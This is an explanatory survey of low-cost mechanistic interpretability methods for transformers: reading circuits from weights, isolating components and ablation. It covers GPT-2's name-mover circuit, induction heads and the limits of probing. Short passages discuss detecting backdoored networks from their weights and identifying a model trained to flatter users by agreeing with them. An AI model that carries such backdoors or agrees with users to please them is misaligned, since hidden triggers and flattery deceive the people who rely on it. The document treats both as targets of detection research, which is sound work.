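# Cheap ways to find a neural network's causal structure: reading weights, isolating parts and ablating in context

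## What a component is and what it means for it to cause an output

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a trained neural network computes its outputs. A network consists of a large set of numbers, called weights, and a fixed set of operations that combine them with an input. Training adjusts the weights until the network does its task well, but it doesn't produce a description of what each part does. Anyone who has the weights can experiment on the network under better conditions than most sciences offer, because they can run the same input repeatedly, record every intermediate number, and change any of those numbers.

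Some of these experiments take very little compute. A researcher can work out from the weights what one part of the network would do, run that part separately, or remove it and see what goes wrong. All three require knowing what the parts are. Most of the published evidence concerns transformers, the design behind almost all current language models.

### From tokens to logits

A transformer language model receives text cut into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token in its vocabulary, it produces a score, called a logit, for how well that token would continue the text. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities.

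In between, the model keeps one vector for every token position. In GPT-2 small, a 124-million-parameter model that OpenAI released in 2019, this vector has 768 numbers. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, set out the picture of it that most later work uses. They call it the residual stream. It starts as the token's embedding, a vector looked up in a table. Then come the layers (twelve in GPT-2 small), each with an attention block and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP) block. A block computes something from the current vector and adds the result back. No block overwrites the stream, so the vector after the last layer $L$ is a sum. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write it as

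$$h_L = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{L} \left( \text{Attn}_k + \text{MLP}_k \right)$$

where $h_0$ is the embedding and the other terms are what the blocks added. A last matrix, the unembedding, converts $h_L$ to logits. Because that step is a matrix multiplication, a logit also breaks up into a sum, with so much from the embedding, so much from this block and so much from that one. Layer normalisation spoils this slightly, as explained below.

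An attention block consists of several heads (twelve per layer in GPT-2 small, so 144 in all) that work independently and add up their outputs. A head moves information from one position to another. At each position it multiplies the stream by three matrices to get a query, a key and a value. The dot product of the query at position $i$ with the key at an earlier position $j$ gives a score, and softmax turns the scores into attention weights $A_{ij}$ that sum to one. The head then adds to position $i$

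$$\sum_j A_{ij} \, W_O W_V \, x_j$$

where $x_j$ is the stream at position $j$, $W_V$ the value matrix and $W_O$ the output matrix. As Elhage and colleagues point out, this separates two matters completely. The query and key matrices together (the QK circuit) fix where the head attends. The value and output matrices together (the OV circuit) fix what it writes once it attends there.

An MLP neuron works at a single position. It takes the dot product of the stream with its input weights, passes the result through a nonlinear function, multiplies its output weights by the resulting number, and adds them to the stream. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang et al., 2026) defines a neuron as this pair of weight vectors, one for detecting a pattern and one for writing a response. The nonlinear function makes neurons harder to analyse than attention heads, whose output is a linear function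 of their input once the attention weights are known.

"Read" and "write" are the usual words for these multiplications and additions, and "component" is the usual word for whatever unit one decides to study. It can be a head, a neuron, a whole layer, or a direction in a layer's output, which is a weighted combination of the output's coordinates. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann et al., 2024), a survey of these choices, notes that heads and neurons are already parts of the model, while a direction has to be found by an additional procedure, such as training a classifier on the activations. A drawback of using neurons is that a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. Single coordinates of the residual stream are even worse units, because one could rotate the whole stream, and every matrix that reads from it or writes to it, without changing the model's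 behaviour.

### Layer normalisation

Before each block, and again before the unembedding, the model rescales the stream:

$$\text{LN}(x) = \frac{x - \mu}{\sigma} \odot \gamma + \beta$$

Here $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the vector's own coordinates, and $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are learned constants. Researchers can fold $\gamma$, $\beta$ and the subtraction of the mean into the neighbouring weight matrices, but they cannot do this with the division by $\sigma$, because $\sigma$ depends on the current vector, and so on every component that has added to it.

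A head can affect the logits of names by writing a large vector that has nothing to do with any name, because the vector makes $\sigma$ bigger and so shrinks what every other component contributes to those logits.

The usual workaround is to record $\sigma$ during a normal run and treat it as a constant. Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) measured the resulting error in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*. For the heads of GPT-2 small, they compared the estimate under a constant $\sigma$ with the exact change in the correct token's logit when they subtracted the head's output from the final stream and normalised again. On average, the two differed by 49% of the size of the effect. They also fine-tuned a version of the model without the varying $\sigma$, which predicted text slightly less well, and there the two numbers agreed exactly. The sum above is therefore useful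 for understanding a transformer, although calculations that rely on it are only rough when $\sigma$ varies.

### Mary, John and the name-mover heads

A recurring example in the literature on these methods is the unfinished sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which most readers would complete with "Mary". In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) named this task indirect object identification and worked out how GPT-2 small does it. They generated sentences from 15 templates with random names, places and objects, and scored the model by the logit difference, the logit of the correct name minus the logit of the other name. The average over 100,000 sentences was 3.56, a difference that makes the correct name about 35 times as probable as the other. The correct name had the higher logit in 99.3% of the sentences.

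The explanation involves 26 of the model's 144 heads. Some act at the second "John" and detect that this name has occurred before. Others, the S-inhibition heads (S for subject), carry this information to the last position and steer attention away from "John". Finally, three name-mover heads attend to the remaining name and copy it to the output. They are numbered 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 (layer first, then head, both counted from zero). Each of the 26 heads matters only at particular positions in the sentence, so the circuit contains just 1.1% of all pairs of a head and a position.

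The task is old for this field and the model is tiny by current standards, but people keep using both because the circuit is understood well enough to check new methods against. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) gives this as one reason for choosing the task, along with the convenience of a one-token answer. It reports 79.7% accuracy for GPT-2 small, well under 99.3%. Accuracy can depend on the prompts and on whether the right name has to score higher than one other name or the whole vocabulary. The task also comes built into software. In *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability*, Seth, Gosalia and colleagues (2026) offer thirteen algorithms for finding circuits, but have so far validated seven of them only on GPT-2 with this task. This calls for some caution, since a method that does well here may be untested on larger models.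 Wang and colleagues took a first look at GPT-2 medium, the next size up, and found that some of the heads writing directly to the output did not attend to the two names.

### Causes and effects inside a network

In a transformer, any component can in principle influence any later one at the same position through the residual stream, and attention extends this influence to later positions. The known architecture therefore rules out very few causal connections. Researchers studying a behaviour want to know which components affect the output, which connections carry the effect, and what information the components carry. The answers make up the behaviour's causal structure. A circuit is a proposed answer to the first two questions.

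To find out, one intervenes. An **intervention** sets a component's output to a chosen value while the rest of the network computes as usual: replace what head 9.9 writes with zeros, say, and see whether "Mary" still beats "John". The idea comes from the philosophy of science. In the version that Millière and Buckner, in *Interventionist Methods for Interpreting Deep Neural Networks*, adopt, X is a direct cause of Y if some possible intervention on X changes Y, or its probability, while everything else stays fixed. The size of an effect is a subtraction:

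$$\text{effect} = M(x) - M(x \mid do(z = \tilde{z}))$$

$M$ is the measure of behaviour (here the logit difference), $x$ is the input, $z$ is the component's output and $\tilde{z}$ is the value that replaces it. The notation $do(\cdot)$ marks a value that the researcher set rather than one that occurred on its own. Zero is one option for $\tilde{z}$, and other choices give different results.

The **total effect** of a component is what this formula gives when everything downstream recomputes. Its **direct effect** is what the formula gives when all later components are held at their original values, so that only the direct path from the component to the output counts. The name movers have a large direct effect because the unembedding uses what they write. The S-inhibition heads influence the output mainly by changing where the name movers attend, and the total effect includes this influence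 but the direct effect doesn't. Mueller and colleagues call the quantity in the formula an indirect effect, because the component lies between the input and the output. Wang and colleagues use "indirect effect" for an effect that passes through another head.

*The Hydra Effect* (2023) reports that in large language models the two measures correlate across components much less than one might expect, partly because removing some heads makes others more important.

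A component or circuit is **necessary** for a behaviour if removing it makes the behaviour worse. The name movers, for example, would be necessary if the model could no longer tell the two names apart without them. A component or circuit is **sufficient** if it produces the behaviour when everything outside it is switched off. Wang and colleagues replaced the output of every head outside their circuit with an average and left the MLPs alone. The circuit's 26 heads kept 87% of the logit difference, so the circuit is close to sufficient among heads.

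A component can be sufficient or necessary for an output without being both. If a model has two identical circuits for one task, and either is enough to get the answer, then each is sufficient and neither is necessary. Someone who removes one at a time will conclude that neither does anything. Real networks have a good deal of this redundancy. In practice, necessity and sufficiency are also matters of degree. According to Barez and colleagues, a circuit is rarely small, necessary and sufficient all at once, and typically accounts for 60 to 80% of the variance in a behaviour.

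### What each method asks

Reading the weights shows what a component *could* do. For head 9.9, this means multiplying its OV matrix by the unembedding and checking whether attending to a name would raise that name's logit. This takes the least compute of the three methods because it needs no forward pass (a run of the model on an input), but it doesn't show which inputs the head receives.

Isolating a part tests what it does alone. One can run the model once on the sentence about Mary and John, keep only what head 9.9 wrote at the last position, and score that against the two names, or run a whole circuit with the rest of the model switched off. A few forward passes are usually enough.

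Ablation in context measures what the model loses on these particular inputs without the component. The researcher replaces the output of head 9.9, runs the rest of the model as usual, and measures how far the logit difference falls from 3.56. Testing every component this way takes about one forward pass per component on the chosen inputs. That is the most compute of the three methods, but still little for a model with 144 heads. Researchers generally write "ablation" or "knockout". The words "in context" are added here to distinguish the method from running a part on its own, and are unrelated to in-context learning, which is a model's ability to pick up a task from examples in its prompt.

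Answering one of these questions does not settle the others. A head whose weights copy names perfectly may never attend to a name in the sentences being studied. Another head may write "Mary" every time, yet removing it may barely reduce the model's performance because backup heads take over.

### Why decoding information does not show its use

Probing, popular since the mid-2010s, is another technique that takes little compute and seems to answer the same questions. A probe is a small classifier that a researcher trains to predict some property from a network's activations, such as whether a sentence is true or how many objects are in a picture. If the probe does well, the activations contain information about the property, but the model may not use it.

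Information can be present in a network's residual stream without any later component responding to it. Millière and Buckner compare this to throwing block letters into a pond. With good enough instruments, one could work out the word they spell from the ripples, but the pond doesn't use the word. A complicated probe may also compute the property itself, by combining information in a way the model never does.

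A probe's accuracy at a position doesn't reliably show whether that position affects the output. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) reports experiments on vision transformers that count objects. In the final layer, a probe could read the count from the positions covering the objects, but swapping in activations from another image at those positions no longer affected the prediction. In the middle layers, the same kind of swap flipped the prediction, although probes recovered little about the count there.

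Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training*, found something similar in BAGEL and Janus-Pro, which have separate pathways for understanding and generating images. Removing a single direction tied to the generation pathway hurt the models more on text puzzles about space than on puzzles about logic, by 16.8 percentage points in BAGEL and 8.0 in Janus-Pro. A probe could also decode spatial information from the understanding pathway, but they found no direction or subspace there whose removal selectively harmed spatial reasoning.

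Examining the probe's weights more closely doesn't help much in finding which features affect the output. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) takes a probe that separates true statements from false ones and breaks it down into features found by a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits activations into many rarely active parts. Ablating the features that best matched the probe's direction seldom changed the model's behaviour. Ablating features chosen for both their match to that direction and how active they were flipped the behaviour in 17.6% of cases, nearly three times as often, a difference that only ablation could reveal.

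*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes kinds of evidence using the computer scientist Judea Pearl's ladder, whose rungs are association, intervention and counterfactual. Evidence from one rung does not support claims on the next. The paper's example is a model refusing a request. If a probe predicts refusals from some layer, that is evidence of association, and a researcher may say that refusal is decodable there. Changing the layer, for example by ablating it, is an intervention. If this changes how often the model refuses, the researcher may claim that effect for the prompts tested, but not that the layer is *the* refusal mechanism or that the result will hold for new kinds of prompt.

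Probes are still useful. Barez and colleagues recommend them for suggesting where to intervene, and for detection, where it doesn't matter whether the model uses the information. They cite a simple linear detector that separated inputs that triggered a model's hidden bad behaviour from ordinary ones, scoring above 99% on a standard measure where chance is 50%. That may be enough for a warning system, but it doesn't explain how the model produces the behaviour.

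## Reading what a component does from its weights

To read what a component does from its weights, we multiply its matrices by the matrices on either side until the product's inputs and outputs are things we can name, usually vocabulary tokens. The model itself computes with these weights, unlike those of a probe, so an effect calculated from them is one the component would have on a suitable input.

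### What a head writes and where it attends

Let $W_E$ be the embedding matrix, with one column per vocabulary token, and $W_U$ the unembedding, with one row per token. Placing a head's OV circuit between them gives a matrix with a row and a column for every token:

$$M_{OV} = W_U \, W_O W_V \, W_E$$

The entry in row $r$ and column $t$ is the amount the head adds to the logit of $r$ when it gives all its attention to token $t$. Sorting a column shows which tokens the head promotes and suppresses when it attends to $t$. Sorting a row shows which attended tokens would raise or lower a particular logit, which is useful for tracing a prediction back to its causes. The diagonal shows how attending to a token changes that token's own logit. A head with a mostly positive diagonal copies what it attends to, and a head with a mostly negative one makes repetition less likely. Adding a constant to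 every logit doesn't change the softmax output, so it is best to subtract each column's mean before comparing columns.

GPT-2 has 50,257 tokens, so the full matrix $W_U W_O W_V W_E$ has about 2.5 billion entries per head, but there is no need to store it. The OV circuit of a GPT-2 small head has rank at most 64, and one can multiply it by the embeddings of only a few hundred names. The full matrix can be summarized by its nonzero eigenvalues, which are the same as those of the 64-by-64 matrix $W_V W_E W_U W_O$. Elhage and colleagues took mostly positive eigenvalues as a sign of copying.

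The corresponding matrix for attention is

$$M_{QK} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{d_h}} \, W_E^\top W_Q^\top W_K \, W_E$$

where $d_h$ is the head's width, 64 here. The entry in row $q$ and column $k$ is the attention score that a position holding $q$ gives to a position holding $k$. A row therefore lists what $q$ attends to, a column lists which tokens attend to $k$, and a large diagonal means that tokens attend to copies of themselves. Softmax runs along a row, so only differences within a row matter, and one should subtract row means before reading down a column.

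Attention also depends on position. GPT-2 adds a position vector to each embedding, and replacing $W_E$ with these vectors gives a position-by-position matrix. If its largest entries are just below the diagonal, the head attends to the previous token. Llama and Gemma models instead rotate queries and keys by an angle that depends on position, so each head has a different QK matrix for every distance between tokens.

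### An example with two tokens

Suppose a model has only the tokens "Mary" and "John" and a stream of two dimensions. The embeddings are $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$, which are orthogonal, and the unembedding uses the same two vectors, so $W_E$ and $W_U$ are both the identity matrix $I$. If a head's OV circuit is minus 2 times the identity, then

$$M_{OV} = I \, (-2I) \, I = \begin{pmatrix} -2 & 0 \\ 0 & -2 \end{pmatrix}$$

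Attending to "John" lowers the logit of "John" by 2 and leaves "Mary" alone, and the reverse holds for attending to "Mary". The head lowers the logit of whatever token it attends to. (Head 10.7 of GPT-2 small does something similar.)

The head's effect at a given position also depends on its attention. Let $M_{QK}$ be 3 times the identity, and let the text be "Mary John". At the position of "John", the scores are 0 for "Mary" and 3 for "John", which softmax turns into attention weights of about 0.05 and 0.95. The head adds −0.1 to the logit of "Mary" and −1.9 to the logit of "John", so it shifts the logit difference by 1.8 in favour of "Mary".

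Real embeddings can't all be orthogonal, because a 768-dimensional space has at most 768 mutually orthogonal directions. If the vector for "John" were $(0.6, 0.8)$, attending to "John" would still lower the logit of "John" by 2, but would also lower the logit of "Mary" by 1.2. Overlaps like this are one source of interference weights.

### Neurons

A neuron $u$ with input weights $w_u$ and output weights $c_u$ adds $\phi(w_u \cdot z)\, c_u$ to the stream, where $z$ is the normalised stream and $\phi$ is the nonlinear function. Each entry of $W_E^\top w_u$ measures how strongly one token's embedding drives the neuron, and each entry of $W_U c_u$ is the change in one token's logit per unit of activation. For a later neuron $v$, the dot product $w_v \cdot c_u$ is the virtual weight from $u$ to $v$.

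A neuron with a negative activation suppresses the tokens at the top of its output list. Many newer models use gated MLPs, in which activations can be strongly negative. Oskin (2026), in *Through the Looking Glass*, found that nearly half the components carrying a prediction in such models had negative activations.

Oskin worked mostly with a model trained for the paper, which has the architecture of GPT-2 small without bias terms. One experiment tested output columns directly by multiplying a single component's activation by four. The logits of the tokens that the component's output column promotes rose by a median of 0.89, compared with 0.05 for the tokens that other edited components promote. An output column is therefore a good guide to what happens if a component becomes more active.

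A component's output column is a poor guide to which predictions the component contributes to in practice. When Oskin collected the predictions that each component helped make, the predicted tokens ranked on average at the 86th percentile of the component's own output list. That narrows the choice to the top seventh of the vocabulary, or about 7,000 tokens. How strongly the component was active explained 52% of the variation in its contributions, and the output column doesn't show that activation strength.

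### Two heads in different layers

To see whether one head feeds a later one, one substitutes the earlier head's output for the later head's input. If the earlier head affects the later one's keys, the matrix to form is

$$C = W_E^\top \, W_{QK}^{(2)} \, W_{OV}^{(1)} \, W_E$$

where $W_{QK} = W_Q^\top W_K$, $W_{OV} = W_O W_V$, and the numbers mark the earlier and the later head. The entry in row $q$ and column $t$ is the score (up to the factor $1/\sqrt{d_h}$) that a position holding $q$ gives to a position into which the earlier head has copied $t$.

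The standard example is the induction head, which completes a pattern that occurred earlier in the text. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) describes it as a pair of heads. In a text that contains "Mary Smith" and later "Mary" again, the earlier head attends one token back from "Smith" and writes "Mary" into the position of "Smith". At the second "Mary", the later head attends to "Smith" because its position contains this mark, and raises the logit of "Smith". This works for any two tokens, including pairs that never occurred in training, and requires at least two layers.

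Each step is visible in the weights. The earlier head's position matrix should have its largest entries just below the diagonal. $C$ should have a large diagonal, so that a token attends to positions that follow an earlier copy of itself. The later head's $M_{OV}$ should have a positive diagonal, because the head has to copy the tokens it attends to.

An earlier head can also affect a later head's queries, in which case one uses the transpose of $W_{QK}^{(2)}$, or its values, for which the product is $W_{OV}^{(2)} W_{OV}^{(1)}$. The S-inhibition heads influence the name movers through their queries. With 144 heads there are thousands of pairs to check, so Elhage and colleagues reduced each product to a single number:

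$$\frac{\lVert W_{QK}^{(2)} W_{OV}^{(1)} \rVert_F}{\lVert W_{QK}^{(2)} \rVert_F \, \lVert W_{OV}^{(1)} \rVert_F}$$

Here $\lVert \cdot \rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. Two random matrices of width 768 give a ratio of about $1/\sqrt{768}$, or 0.036, so the ratio for a pair of heads is meaningful only if it is well above that. Even a high ratio doesn't show what passes between the two heads, and finding that out still requires looking at $C$.

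This analysis was most complete for small models without MLPs. Olsson and colleagues write that it becomes much more complicated in large models with MLPs. For those models, they instead defined induction heads by how the heads behave on repeated random tokens.

### Choosing inputs, normalisation and units

The formulas above use raw embeddings. These are correct for heads in the first layer, apart from position, but a later head never receives a raw embedding by itself, so a test that uses raw embeddings can miss that the head copies. In Oskin's model, a measure of how far the stream still points towards the current token fell from 0.45 at the start to 0.003 one layer later. A common remedy for GPT-2 is to run each token through the first MLP and use the result in place of $W_E$. To test the name movers this way, Wang and colleagues took the vector for a name after the first MLP, multiplied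 it by the head's OV matrix and the unembedding, and checked whether the same name was among the five highest logits. The name was among them in over 95% of cases for all three name movers, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

Folding layer normalisation into a matrix $W$ that reads from the stream gives

$$W \, \text{LN}(x) = \frac{1}{\sigma} W' x + W\beta, \qquad W' = W \, \text{diag}(\gamma) \left( I - \tfrac{1}{d} \mathbf{1}\mathbf{1}^\top \right)$$

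where $d$ is the width of the stream and $\mathbf{1}$ is a vector of ones. One uses $W'$ wherever the formulas above have $W$. Leaving out $\gamma$ would give some coordinates too much weight and others too little. How much harm the remaining factor $1/\sigma$ does depends on the matrix. The factor is always positive, so it can't change a sign or reorder the tokens within a column of $M_{OV}$. In $M_{QK}$, however, every attended position has its own $\sigma$, which can change which of two positions gets more attention.

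There is also a choice between single units and combinations of them. For a head, a singular value decomposition splits the OV circuit into at most 64 pairs of directions:

$$W_O W_V = \sum_k s_k \, u_k v_k^\top$$

The head detects $v_k$ and writes $u_k$, scaled by $s_k$. Multiplying $v_k$ by the embeddings and $u_k$ by the unembedding gives two lists of tokens for each pair. Flipping the signs of $u_k$ and $v_k$ together leaves the head unchanged, so both ends of both lists need reading. The head's 64 value channels are harder to interpret one at a time, because one could mix them by any invertible matrix, undo the mixing in $W_O$, and have exactly the same head. In an MLP, single neurons are usually the safer choice, because the nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately. Singular vectors of an MLP matrix mix neurons and ignore this step.

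### Which layer's coordinates to use

Each layer changes the residual stream, so the direction that represents a token near the output may not represent it in the middle of the model. Oskin's results suggest that this matters more than the other choices.

The proposed solution is a separate table of tokens for each layer. To build it, one puts a token $t$ at a fixed position in several texts, records the input to that layer's MLP, and averages over the texts. Calling the average $\tilde{E}[l,t]$, the predicted drive of token $t$ on neuron $u$ is

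$$s_u(t) = (w_u - \bar{w}_u) \cdot (\tilde{E}[l,t] - \bar{E}[l])$$

where the bars mark averages that one subtracts. This takes some forward passes, so it is no longer a reading of the weights alone, but it involves no training.

Oskin compared what one component in the middle of the model writes with what the next one responds to. The correlation was −0.02, which looks like no connection, when the writer was scored through the unembedding and the reader in its own layer's coordinates. It rose to +0.28 for the same connections when both were scored in the reader's coordinates, which is still modest but beat a random control in 76% of cases.

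The difference was larger for input weights. For each neuron, Oskin used the weights to predict which eight of 512 frequent tokens would activate it most, then measured which eight actually did by substituting the tokens into other texts. Decoding through the output vocabulary recovered 7% of the measured list, compared with 1.6% for guessing. Decoding through the layer's own table recovered nearly five of the eight tokens, a score of 58.9% on a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect agreement. The measured list is itself somewhat unstable. Two measurements agreed on 64% of the tokens when each used eight texts, and on 86% when each used 96.

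Agreement gets worse further down the list. When Oskin used the weights to pick the top 256 of the 512 tokens, they did worse than random selection. This happens because GELU, the model's nonlinear function, reaches its minimum at an input of about −0.75 and rises back towards zero for more negative inputs. A token that drives a neuron strongly downwards can therefore have a higher activation than one that drives it down slightly. Agreement stayed almost the same down the whole list in a version of the model with a sigmoid function, which always rises, and in the value channels of attention heads, which have no nonlinear function between their weights and what they collect. For an ordinary neuron, only the top of the list is safe to use, and the eight strongest tokens accounted for just 18% of a typical neuron's total response.

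Good agreement may also be a sign of a bad model. Oskin trained eight copies that differed only in their random starting point and the order of the data, and three of them trained poorly. On a stricter version of the eight-token test, the three poor copies scored between 40.7% and 49.2%, and the five good ones between 33.6% and 38.4%. (The stricter version ranks tokens by how consistently they activate a neuron, so these figures aren't comparable with 58.9%.) The streams of the poor copies varied along fewer independent directions, 30 to 46 in the early layers compared with 98 to 107 in the good copies, which makes them easier to predict. Comparisons of how readable models' weights are should therefore also report how well each model predicts text.

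### WeightLens

Reading every component by hand is impractical. *Circuit Insights* (Golimblevskaia, Jain and colleagues, 2025) introduces WeightLens, a tool that automates the procedure. It works on transcoders, which are networks trained to imitate an MLP layer using many features that are rarely active. Like a neuron, a transcoder feature has an input vector and an output vector.

WeightLens multiplies a feature's input vector by the embeddings and keeps the outliers, which are tokens at least 4 standard deviations above the mean in GPT-2 and 4.5 in Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B. It then computes the virtual weights from all features in earlier layers, again keeps the outliers, and adds the tokens that describe those features. Finally, it runs each candidate token through the model alone and discards those that don't activate the feature. It can also use the output vector to list tokens the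 feature promotes, but it doesn't check them this way.

Golimblevskaia and colleagues introduced the check because the weights alone were often misleading. One feature in layer 20 of Gemma-2-2B responds to the word "all", but the tokens with the strongest direct connection to it were "Penh", "Gaulle" and "Permanente", none of which activates it. Its strongest connection to an earlier feature gave the right answer, since the embeddings closest to that earlier feature were "All", "all" and "ALL". However, the check can drop relevant words. A feature for plotting code in Python had a strong connection from an earlier feature for words like "plots", but WeightLens dropped those words because they didn't activate the plotting feature without the surrounding code.

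The baselines were two sets of feature descriptions, one from Neuronpedia, a public database of features, and one from a method called MaxAct*. Language models had written both sets after seeing texts that strongly activate each feature. The test covered about 250 features per layer of Gemma-2-2B. WeightLens generally scored higher on whether a description was precise enough for writing new texts that activate the feature, and on whether the feature responded more to matching texts than to others. MaxAct* and Neuronpedia scored higher on whether the feature responded only to what the description covered, because WeightLens misses uses that depend on context.

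WeightLens found descriptions that passed its check for 58.8% of features in GPT-2, 32.7% in Gemma and 25.4% in Llama. The baseline descriptions were also worse for the features WeightLens couldn't describe. Most features in Gemma and Llama depend on context, so a list of tokens won't describe them however well one reads the weights.

### Language models as readers of weights

Takehi and colleagues at MIT reported in 2026 that GPT-6 Astra, a language model from OpenAI, could tell what small networks do from their weights printed as text. For example, it named the right game for all four game-playing networks. Two papers from November 2026 tested the claim with Claude Opus 5.5, a model from Anthropic. *Same Fix, Different Weights* (Kundu, 2026) repeated the original tasks on mostly new networks, with several attempts at each and grading rules fixed in advance. *Can an LLM Actually Reason and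 Program about Neural Network's Weights* (Ahmed, 2026) used image classifiers of about 125,000 parameters, mostly with a single attempt.

| Test | Task | Claude received | Correct | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kundu | Name the Atari game a network plays | 13,586 weights as text | 14 of 20 | 5 of 20 expected from guessing among the four games |
| Kundu | Name the control task | Weights as text | 13 of 40 | 47 of 56 answers, including those on rearranged copies, followed the network's shape |
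| Kundu | Name the shape an image generator draws | 28,000 weights as text | 9 of 15 | All answers on circles described handwritten digits |
| Kundu | Find the induction head | 7.1 million weights, with Python | 15 of 15 | Kundu found the true head by running the model |
| Kundu | Name the training language | The same | 5 of 15 | The answer was "English" every time |
| Kundu | Pick the model trained to agree with users | Two language models, with Python | 6 of 6 | 3 of 6 expected by chance |
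| Ahmed | Name classes after reordering the outputs | Weights as text | 0 of 9 pairs | The grouping of the outputs was correct |
| Ahmed | Name classes of satellite images | Weights as text | 0 of 6 | The network itself was 99.57% accurate |

Claude did best where the answer followed from the matrix products described above. In the induction-head task it had only the middle layers of a small language model, without embeddings, and was not allowed to run any part of the network. In all 15 attempts it computed the QK and OV products of each head and tested pairs of heads for composition, using random matrices for comparison, though nothing in the prompt suggested this. It was less reliable at finding the heads that attend to the previous token. In the model trained on Python code it never found the strongest of these heads, which was in the third layer, because it had concluded that they must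 be in the first layer.

For the model trained to agree with users, Claude used the diagonal entries of $M_{OV}$ to measure how strongly each head copies answer labels such as "A" or "3". This identified the right model in all six attempts, though they covered only three pairs of models. The heads Claude named as the location of the behaviour failed Kundu's test of whether they attend much more to the user's suggestion in the agreeable model. Kundu didn't ablate these heads, so it is still unknown whether they cause the behaviour.

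Claude did badly on questions about what inputs and outputs meant unless the network was familiar. For the Atari games, it correctly found which of the console's 128 bytes of memory had the largest weights, but for two of the games it identified what those bytes stored from memory maps it had seen in training. It got Ms. Pac-Man wrong in all five attempts because it had no map that fitted.

Ahmed's reordered classifier best separates the ability to find structure in the weights from the ability to name what it represents. The network sorts small photographs from CIFAR-10, a common test set, into four kinds of vehicle and six kinds of animal. Ahmed moved the vehicles to different output numbers without changing anything else. Claude still found the group of four outputs in the weights, but it named them according to the usual order of CIFAR-10, so it mistook vehicles for animals. On the original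 network, it had described the limit accurately: "The weights show which outputs pair up, but not which member is which." With the satellite images, it correctly noticed that a feature for dark green favoured one output, but it called that output "frog" when the class was trees.

Control tests revealed some of this guesswork. Claude recognised all ten of Kundu's untrained networks as untrained. When Ahmed scrambled the values within each array of the CIFAR-10 network, Claude still guessed CIFAR-10, though its stated confidence fell from 90% to 45%.

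Combining many steps remains the main difficulty even for a model trained specifically to read weights. In *Weight Oracles*, Kabra, Venhoff and Schroeder de Witt (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter language model to predict the output of transformers with about 2,000 parameters from their weights. When the model had to work through an entire MLP block in one pass, its accuracy plateaued at 45%, the same as when the MLP's weights are ignored. It reached 99% on new networks when it handled one matrix at a time and ordinary code did the rest.

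### Possible effects and actual effects

The main advantage of reading weights is that the result holds for every input, including ones nobody has thought to test. This is useful for detecting backdoors, which are behaviours that appear only when the input contains a secret trigger. Kabra and colleagues trained a second reader on harmless oddities in small networks, then tested it on networks with backdoors. It ranked a network with a backdoor above a clean one 89% of the time when the trigger had to pass through an attention head, and 74% of the time when the backdoor mostly avoided attention, where chance is 50%. A hand-made statistic for attention weights scored 93% on the first kind of backdoor but only 52% on the second.

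Reading a component's weights can establish what it would do directly to the output, or to another component, given a certain input. Oskin tested this by using the same calculation to write new weights. Oskin picked two unrelated tokens and a neuron that was hardly ever active, then set the neuron's input weights to detect one token, using the layer's own table, and its output weights to promote the other. At positions with the detected token, the promoted token rose from 578th to first among the model's predictions. Its rank hardly changed elsewhere.

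The weights alone don't show whether the right input ever occurs. $M_{OV}$ describes the head's effect only when the head attends to the token in question, and $M_{QK}$ gives only the part of the attention score that comes from a given pair of tokens.

The weights of a single component also don't show its indirect effects. A head in the first layer of GPT-2 small has one direct route to the output. In each of the eleven later layers, what it writes can either stay in the stream or pass through one of twelve heads, which makes $13^{11}$ routes, or about 1.8 trillion, before counting any MLP. Most carry almost nothing, but the rest can matter a lot. In Oskin's model, a quarter of the components were never among the strongest direct contributors to any prediction, and many of these were among the main inputs to the components that were. One can multiply the matrices along any single route, but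 how much passes through it depends on the attention weights and activations at every step, which exist only when the model runs on a particular input.

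## Telling which weights matter to the model's behaviour

Multiplying a network's matrices together gives a number for every pair of units, including unrelated pairs. Some of these irrelevant numbers are as large as the useful ones, so anyone who reads weights needs a way to check which weights affect the model's predictions on real text, and whether they make those predictions better or worse.

### Why a large weight may do nothing useful

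Because the vectors of different tokens overlap, a head that promotes one token often promotes others too. Suppose a stream of two dimensions holds three tokens, A = (1, 0), B = (0, 1) and C = (0.6, 0.8), and the model uses these vectors for both the embedding and the unembedding. One head has a single job, which is to copy C. The simplest OV circuit for this detects the vector of C and writes the same vector. If $c$ is that vector, the effect of each attended token (columns, in the order A, B, C) on each logit (rows) is

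$$M_{OV} = W_U \, c \, c^\top W_E = \begin{pmatrix} 0.36 & 0.48 & 0.6 \\ 0.48 & 0.64 & 0.8 \\ 0.6 & 0.8 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

When the head attends to C, it raises C's logit by 1, as intended. It also raises B's logit by 0.8, which is unnecessary.

No other OV circuit would fix this. An OV circuit in two dimensions has only four numbers to set the matrix's nine entries. Because C = 0.6A + 0.8B, anything the head writes changes C's logit by 0.6 times the change in A's logit plus 0.8 times the change in B's. The head therefore can't raise C's logit without also raising A's or B's.

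Whether the connection from C to B is an interference weight depends on how often B follows C in the text. The same 0.8 would be useful if B often followed C, but it is at best irrelevant if B never does. In a stream with hundreds of dimensions, other components can lower B at the positions where this head wrongly raises it. The model therefore loses little by keeping the connection and gains room to represent another token.

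Removing harmful weights can improve a model. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) introduces a method for ranking weights by importance and tests it on a toy network with 128 by 128 virtual weights, which Olah, Turner and Conerly designed in 2025 to study interference. Setting the lowest-ranked weights to zero lowered the network's loss. A different method was better at identifying the weights known to be important, so the best ranking may depend on its purpose.

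### A small language model written out in full

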